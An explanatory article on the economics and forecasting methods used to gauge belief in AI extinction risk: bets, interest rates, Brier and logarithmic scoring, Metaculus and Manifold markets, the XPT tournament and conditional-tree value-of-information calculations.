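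Colbourn staked much more, but he also wanted publicity. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn replied that his main motive was to show how serious he was. Paying about €5,000 extra is some evidence that he was sincere, but a campaigner might also spend that much on publicity.

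Another commenter on Caplan's post described a different bet that would reveal more. The commenter had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky only if the chance of this outcome is below 1%. He can be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive and still not lose, so the bet comes closer to testing what he claims. But an optimist who expects no superintelligence this century has little reason to take the other side.

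### Betting on protective policies

Instead of betting on extinction, people can also bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. A pessimist who wins such a bet is more likely to live to use the money.

Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 10% chance, expects an 80% chance of survival with it and 40% without it, and values only money that they live to spend. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes costs 10 cents. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.80 × 90 cents, or 7.2 cents, and the expected loss is 0.90 × 0.40 × 10 cents, or 3.6 cents. The pessimist would therefore buy the contract at any price up to 18 cents, even though the market price of 10 cents matches their own estimate of the moratorium's chances.

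A bet on a moratorium solves the problem of collecting, but it is harder to interpret. Someone who pays 18 cents might think a moratorium 18% likely and have no fear of AI. An observer would need to know the buyer's own forecast of the politics to tell how much of the price reflects fear. The bet also gives whoever takes the other side a reason to lobby against the moratorium. If Congress passes one, the pessimist will have been right about Congress but not necessarily about AI, since Congress may act on a mistaken fear or ignore a justified one.

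### Would a sincere pessimist borrow?

A prepaid bet is very close to a loan. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* calculates that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at 7.18% a year with all interest due at the end. Banks lend far more than Caplan does, often at lower rates. Caplan therefore argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow massively and enjoy their final years, but he has never met one who claims to do so.

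The force of this argument depends on how likely people think the catastrophe is. Consider someone who will earn $100,000 in this decade and $100,000 in the next, if it comes. They can borrow at no interest after inflation, and they value a given percentage increase in spending equally in either decade. The best amount to borrow against the second decade is $100,000 × p / (2 − p), where p is the chance that it never comes. At 90% that is about $82,000, a massive loan, but at 50% it is $33,000 and at 20% only $11,000.

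If loans cost 4% a year after inflation, the person with the 20% fear should save about $7,000 rather than borrow, while an unworried person should save $16,000. Caplan would see that the worried person had savings and conclude that their fear wasn't sincere.

People who bet on a catastrophe that doesn't happen also have to live with their debts. A reply to *You can't really bet on doom* applies the card-game advice to "play to your outs", which means that a player who will probably lose should plan for the cards that would still allow a win. If there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight, retirement savings matter only in the other 5% of cases, but they matter a great deal in those. This is a good reason not to risk ruin, though it doesn't explain why someone who believed the chance was 95% would save as much as everybody else.

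Borrowing is also harder than Caplan suggests. Colbourn had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he might lose the collateral if prices fell. Most mortgages require payments from the first month, so they provide less money to spend before the catastrophe than a prepaid bet of the same size.

*You can't really bet on doom* reports that a fatal diagnosis has only moderate effects on donations, investment and spending, apart from medical costs. It also suggests that campaigners avoid strange financial behavior so that officials and funders take them seriously. The lack of borrowing is therefore weak evidence against the sincerity of most worried people, who might have good reasons for it or might simply behave like other people facing death. It is stronger evidence against the sincerity of someone who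 says that extinction within ten years is 99% certain and still pays into a pension, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

### What interest rates reveal

A single pessimist's finances may be odd, but a fear that many investors shared should affect the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, and so would the hope of enormous growth. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have little. Both would lend less and try to borrow more. In the standard formula,

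r = ρ + σg

r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is expected growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending to a feast after a famine. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extra 10% annual chance of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore r, by about ten percentage points.

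Actual rates are far below that. The US government's 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March 31, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are badly mistaken. Someone who believes investors are mistaken can bet that rates will rise. The bet could pay off before the catastrophe, as soon as other investors become frightened, but it would never pay off if the catastrophe surprised them.

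The argument works best against the belief that upheaval is both near and very likely. An annual extinction risk of 1% would add only about one percentage point to the interest rate, yet over 30 years it would amount to a 26% chance of extinction. Rates have risen by more than three points since the depths of the pandemic, and Halperin thinks this probably has more to do with monetary policy and inflation than with AI. He also concedes that even an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Rates could therefore already reflect a risk that most people would call intolerable, without anyone noticing.

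There is some evidence that people save less when they expect shorter lives. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where savings and spending on education rose after a new AIDS treatment lengthened life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had personal, well-established reasons to revise their life expectancy. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how fear of human extinction affects interest rates.

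Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would go up. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy something in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people might save more for it, which would lower rates.

The economist Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households will control automated labor according to their wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that this substantially raises interest rates beforehand. His later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In that model, the rate on safe loans can fall to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Both models concern growth, and neither shows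 that widespread fear of extinction would leave rates low. But they make it much harder to infer investors' expectations from a single interest rate.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In the simplest version of the theory, this would mean that the average release reduced the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if news of faster progress toward AGI made both less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including that AI might enrich people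 who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extends an earlier version of the study to more open models, which anyone can download and modify. Bond yields fell by roughly a tenth of a point around the 24 closed releases but rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Investors may be reacting to AI, but nobody can yet tell from bond prices whether they fear extinction.

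### Betting on upheaval instead

Bettors can avoid the problem of collecting their winnings after a catastrophe by betting on an outcome that most of them would survive. Yudkowsky did this when he bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a mathematics contest. Most of the larger bets concern economic growth.

In a bet between Caplan and Karnofsky, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output quadruples or halves by 2044, and Caplan wins $1,000 if it does neither. These stakes imply a one-in-six probability that Karnofsky wins. Quadrupling by 2044 would take average growth of about 7.2% a year, and Caplan reports that Karnofsky thinks his own side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse, and the bet covers both outcomes.

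A win might also show very little about catastrophe. If output quadruples, people could be rich and safe, or AI systems could be building things for their own purposes while humans look on. If output halves, something terrible has happened, but the terms don't require AI to have caused it, so an ordinary nuclear war would count. A Caplan victory would be just as ambiguous, since a dictator could use AI to rule the world for twenty years with growth of 3%. The bet is cancelled if either man dies, so neither would collect if humanity went extinct.

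The largest of these bets dates from August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) repeats its line that "a bet is a tax on bullshit", but accepts that both sides are sincere and leans toward Moll's side.

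| Clause | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Growth counts only above the highest earlier level, at least a year before | A rebound from a recession | A war boom, like the one in the early 1940s |
| Only human beings count as population | Official statistics that count AI systems as people, which would lower output per person | Growth that enriches only a few people |
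| A result between 14.5% and 15.5% waits for the government's third estimate | A win based on an early figure that soon changes | A later revision that shows the wrong side won |
| The bet settles as soon as a quarter qualifies | Waiting until 2034 for money that may matter less by then | A catastrophe before the growth shows up in the statistics |
| Payments rise with consumer prices | Inflation | A boom so large that the winnings seem trivial |
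| No escrow | Locking up $300,000 for more than seven years | Default, since only the bettors' reputations secure the money |

The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth only if a dollar is worth the same with or without it. If MacAskill's side would value a dollar half as much in a boom, they would need a probability of at least one in three to break even. The bet in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* deals with this problem by tying the stakes to the stock market. Caplan owes Matthew Barnett the later value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in 2023 if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. Otherwise, Barnett owes him the later value of $500 invested the same way. Shares would probably rise in a boom, so Barnett's winnings should keep some of their importance. MacAskill would instead have his winnings go to a charity that works on AI safety or other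 existential risks, which might need money more in a boom than he would.

If the fast-growth side wins, it will be hard to defend Caplan's view that building permits, regulators and hundreds of other bottlenecks will stop AI from transforming the economy quickly. Many arguments for catastrophe depend on AI being able to transform it that fast. But the same growth could come from systems that do exactly what their owners want, so a skeptic could lose the bet and still reasonably expect no disaster. If Moll's side wins, people who expected a boom by 2033 will have been wrong about the date, or about growth altogether. Those who fear an engineered virus will have learned much less, because terrorists could make one with an AI that has barely affected GDP.

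## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Forecasting sites and expert panels, unlike bets, don't need someone to take the other side. They reward forecasters with points, rank or prize money according to a scoring rule. Under the usual rules, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but only if someone is left to score the forecasts.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the formula as (Y − q)², where q is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, or 0.5 in AI Impacts' version, which adds the squared differences for both outcomes. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.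 It is never above zero, and higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer. Someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six believes the chance is 17%, but under this rule reporting 17% averages 0.72, while reporting 5% averages 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster does better by reporting 17%, which averages −0.45, than by reporting 5%, which averages −0.54.

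The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when something improbable happens. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and it occurred. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic rule partly because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events.

### Why the best answer is near zero

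Metaculus rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. If q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q). The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores range from −897 to +99.9.

Consider someone who believes that humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct before 2100:

| Answer | Points if humanity survives | Points if it doesn't | Average if both count | Average if only survivors are scored |
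|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | +85 | −232 | +53 | +76 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | +0.2 | +90 |

The lowest probability the site allows is always the best answer, even for someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely, because nobody will be alive to lose 897 points if extinction happens. If both outcomes counted, the honest answer would be far better. In comments, some Metaculus users have recommended giving the lowest answer, at least half jokingly.

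Metaculus forecasters have an incentive to report a lower risk of extinction than they believe, but it is weak. The points arrive in 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead. Metaculus also ranks people by a Peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. If all the others answer 1% and humanity survives, someone who answered 0.1% beats them by less than one point. Such small and distant rewards also give forecasters little reason to research extinction risk carefully.

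Other scoring systems distort forecasts differently. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined sites that rank people by how far their average Brier score beats the crowd's. If the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster is certain it won't happen, answering 0% gains at most 0.0025. Good forecasters on these sites beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so even a correct answer would lower their average, and they rank higher by skipping the question. Sempere and Lawsen found the opposite problem on Metaculus, which then rewarded total points, so people gained by answering even when they had nothing to add. One of them, who was in the site's top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median on every question. Metaculus has since changed its main score, and many of its tournaments now hide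 the crowd's answer at first, but it can't hide an extinction forecast that has been public for years.

### What the platforms show

Three Metaculus questions are about human extinction or something close to it: jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). Others, including the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), are about smaller catastrophes and what would follow them.

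| Question | Median answer | Forecasters | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100 | 1% | about 1,700 | November 2025 |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
| The population falls by at least 10% within five years, before 2100 | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, an AI failure causes it | 27% | 433 | October 2025 |
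| If an AI catastrophe occurs, it kills at least 95% of people | 45% | 241 | December 2024 |
| If the population falls below 400 million, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 | October 2025 |

The first two answers look contradictory, since AI can't be more likely to wipe out humanity than all causes together. The mismatch is more likely to come from different people answering than from the questions' different definitions. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that Metaculus answers on the same topic can be inconsistent because each question attracts different users. An outcome with a few thousand survivors would count for lbiii's question and not for jzima's, but that could hardly account for half the risk.

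If "catastrophe" means the same thing in all of the last four answers, multiplying them gives the probability of extinction that begins with an AI catastrophe: 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.45 × 0.22, or about 0.9%. That is close to the 1% for all causes, so the forecasts are more consistent than they were when *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared them. At that time, the crowd gave extinction a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of humanity. Both could be right only if about one in forty such collapses ended in extinction.

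A median can also describe most forecasters well while hiding a minority who give much higher probabilities. In January 2025, when lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Eight people answering 99.9% and the other 36 answering 1% would produce roughly those figures.

Traders on Manifold bet play money, called mana, which gives them little incentive to price extinction accurately. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* points out that people who buy "yes" on extinction would be dead if they won, and people who buy "no" can earn more elsewhere. If the price of extinction by 2040 is 10%, a "no" share costs 90 mana and pays 100 about fourteen years later, a return of less than 0.8% a year. A pessimist has no financial reason to push the price up and an optimist has little reason to push it down, so it can stay wherever the last trader left it. Kendiukhov's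 *AI Doom Markets* lists several such markets, which a commenter called "mana-weighted polls". One is on how AI will kill everyone, if it does, and the leading answer when he wrote was that AI would gradually monopolize resources.

On some Manifold questions, the winning traders can survive to collect. *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* asks what probability of an AI catastrophe before 2075 a panel in 2100 will think people should have given in 2023. Seventeen traders put it at 38%. But the panel will consist of survivors, who may conclude from their survival that the danger was small, and traders who expect this should bet on a lower number. The market on a rogue AI killing a million people, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, also leaves most traders alive to collect. Its prices add up to a 78% chance by 2100, but it had only eight traders.

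### How long an exaggerator could go unnoticed

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whom to trust, because ordinary records hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never answers below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

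G's lowest answer is ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters answer differently only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below ε. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier score, so over all events it is proportional to ε² and ε³. Luck makes each forecaster's average score vary by √(V/N), where V is the variance of a single score and N is the number of forecasts. F's advantage can be detected only when it is larger than this variation, which requires about 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹² when ε = 0.01.

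The algebra is right but omits the constants. With them included, F's advantage is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule, where V is 1/4, and ε³/3 under the Brier score, where V is 7/180. F then needs about two billion forecasts for a 95% chance of winning under the logarithmic rule and two trillion under the Brier score, so the published numbers are, if anything, too low.

They depend heavily, however, on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. In that case, most of the luck comes from events like coin flips, on which F and G are equally good. If both answered the same questions, their scores on every event above 1% would be identical and cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only around 1,000 of these would concern events below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events could need only that many questions. It could be shorter still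 if G exaggerated wildly. If the true probability of each event were one in a million and G answered 1% every time, 300 independent questions would probably all resolve no. If G were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

So a deliberate test could detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, though telling one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 such questions. But a forecaster might judge earthquake risks accurately and exaggerate only about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. This is a better reason than the trillion forecasts to doubt that a track record carries over to forecasts of extinction, and they use it to argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

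They also suspect that the logarithmic rule inflates the answers. They think a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should choose the higher end, because giving 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity. But the best answer under any proper rule is the average of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the best answer is about 1%, which is the forecaster's actual probability. On extinction questions, no one is ever penalized for answering too low, which encourages lower answers. Metaculus does push some answers up, though, because it accepts nothing below 0.1%, so a user who thinks the risk is one in a million has to behave like G and enter a higher number.

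### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that can't talk to each other, and asks everyone the same question. The organizer then pays each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other group's median, so the prizes can go out the same week even if the question is about 2100.

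Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other does not obviously reward the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three give the same answer, nobody gains by changing alone. But suppose Anna always does the serious work, the others know someone like her is taking part, and everyone who does the work reaches the same number. Then Bob and Charlie must do it too, or they will miss the prize.

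A small model shows when this breaks down. Suppose Anna cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, and loses in proportion to the square of each error. Her best answer is then

f = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to answer) / (α + π)

If a forecaster expects the others to be unbiased, she expects their estimate to match her own, so she reports what she believes. If she thinks the right answer is 2% but expects the others to say 10%, and the prize for matching them matters three times as much to her as telling the truth, she should answer 8%. A larger prize would then move her answer further from what she believes. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have no reason to expect bias from one another. That is plausible for elections, where such records exist, but not for extinction.

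The method can fail in three other ways. A forecaster who has found an obscure article may ignore it, since the other group probably hasn't seen it. Large groups help, because if each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Forecasters may also be lazy, or agree on an answer with a friend in the other group.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to predict ten quantities for June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In a second group, the winners would be those whose predictions came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in a control group they would be chosen at random. On the main measure, the panel group did as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40), and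 both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the panel group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

This is decent evidence that people will work hard to match a good panel. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were trying to predict the facts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the answer, than to two groups predicting each other. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's forecasts of how 13 policies and combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, so that study mainly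 shows that the method is workable.

Scoring extinction forecasts by how well they predict another group's forecasts works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Someone predicting oil prices can look up today's price, but a forecaster who spends a week on AI extinction may learn every argument and get no closer to the right number. If both groups make the same mistake, the scoring will reward them for it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that published medians now give forecasters an easy number to aim for. A forecaster guessing what others will say about AI extinction can start from the last tournament's result and adjust it slightly, so later panels might agree more closely without anyone having learned anything.

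### What percentage of the panel?

Researchers can mistake a forecast about forecasters for a forecast about the world. An early wave of LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks. FRI initially made this mistake in its report by stating that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

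The experts had answered a different question. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal then worked out how much the answers to the two questions could differ.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't, because they are enthusiasts or read the scenario loosely. When asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", the expert should answer 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 15, or 22.5%, which is more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. Another expert might think rapid progress is impossible but expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.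 If their answers were read as probabilities, both experts would appear to give rapid progress about a 23% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists to forecast the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. FRI accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording can't fix the answers, because at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question, and nobody knows how many others gave the probability of the scenario itself. In a later wave, described in FRI's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive.

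### Four months of argument

The XPT avoided this confusion by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

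The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The AI experts' answers also varied widely, with a quarter at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

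Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite payments for persuasion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

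Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave more mundane explanations. They had argued through written comments. One, whose team had about a dozen members with mostly anonymous usernames, recalled that replies usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Perhaps better conversations would have changed more minds. The institute has since tried to find out which nearer-term events would change them.

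The format of the question also affected the answers, at least among the public. When FRI asked a public sample for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who had thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, far more than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

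Participants who were better at predicting others gave lower risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the total extinction risk by 2100 according to the best and worst fifths of each group at this task:

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the people who understood their opponents best gave lower risk estimates. But this pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants are near 1%, someone at 1% will predict their estimates well without understanding anyone, and someone at 30% will miss badly. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million may be just as far off proportionally, but will miss by only about one percentage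 point.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fear

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On AI, both groups had expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
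| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four events happened largely because language models improved quickly, so they aren't independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Counted as one event, they favor the experts by something like three to one. That is a real advantage, but the experts still gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten.

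The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts expected faster change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

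FRI compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their long-run forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support dismissing high estimates of extinction risk as the work of bad forecasters, or claiming that the tournament's best forecasters were especially worried. Settling the argument by track record would require other evidence of forecasting skill.

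Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-run risk. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so participants scored better if they expected little change. The two sides disagree about whether that expectation is a good one for forecasting AI.

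Despite the lack of correlation, some forecasters still have reason to revise their forecasts. A superforecaster who gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance because capable systems seemed far off has good reason to raise that number after the Olympiad result, whatever their score on hydrogen. One who expected capable systems but trusted people to keep control of them has learned much less from that result.

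The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result would favor the experts by nine to one on the arrival of AGI, but people could still disagree about whether AGI will kill everyone.

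## Finding nearer indicators of a distant catastrophe

The question of whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 may not resolve for decades, so forecasters look for indicators that resolve by about 2030. They call the question about 2100 the "ultimate question", and they call an indicator a "crux" if it would change the minds of two people who disagree about that question.

Simple arithmetic connects these forecasts. If U is the catastrophe and c is the indicator,

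P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + (1 − P(c)) × P(U|¬c)

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and gives an indicator a 20% chance of happening. If they would raise the risk to 15% if the indicator happened (P(U|c) = 15%), then to be consistent they must lower it to 2.5% if it doesn't (P(U|¬c) = 2.5%). Someone who wouldn't become less worried in that case isn't really treating the indicator as a warning sign.

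### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram of such forecasts. It starts with today's estimate and branches at each indicator, with a new estimate at the end of every branch. McCaslin and colleagues built their trees from the 24 interviews that led to their 75 questions. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and then named events, at least 10% likely, that would raise it, usually at three successive dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Even so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of likelier but duller ones.

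Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings to help choose a shortlist, which the superforecasters studied for about 20 minutes per question. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. All eight were skeptics, with an average extinction estimate of 0.25%. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was 16.8%, each rated a few questions from the shortlist.

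Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the highest-scoring questions together and gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. On average, they would multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did.

### What an answer is worth

Value of information (VOI) measures how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They calculate it for a yes and for a no, and weight each by its probability:

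VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

For a yes-or-no event, the divergence between a new probability q and an old probability p is

D(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The result is the improvement in logarithmic score on the ultimate question that a forecaster expects from learning the answer.

A forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1% is already almost certain, so even the best indicator can't be expected to teach them much. To compare this person with someone at 25%, the researchers divide the VOI by its maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself. That maximum equals the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is:

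Percentage of maximum = 100 × VOI / H(U), where H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if AI systems were shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts and elections by 2030. The superforecaster gave this indicator only a 0.5% chance of occurring.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
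| Risk if the event doesn't happen | (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995 | 0.050% |
| Divergence if it happens | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.001) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.999) | 0.367 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | the same formula, with 0.050% in place of 10% | 0.00015 |
| VOI | 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 | 0.0020 |
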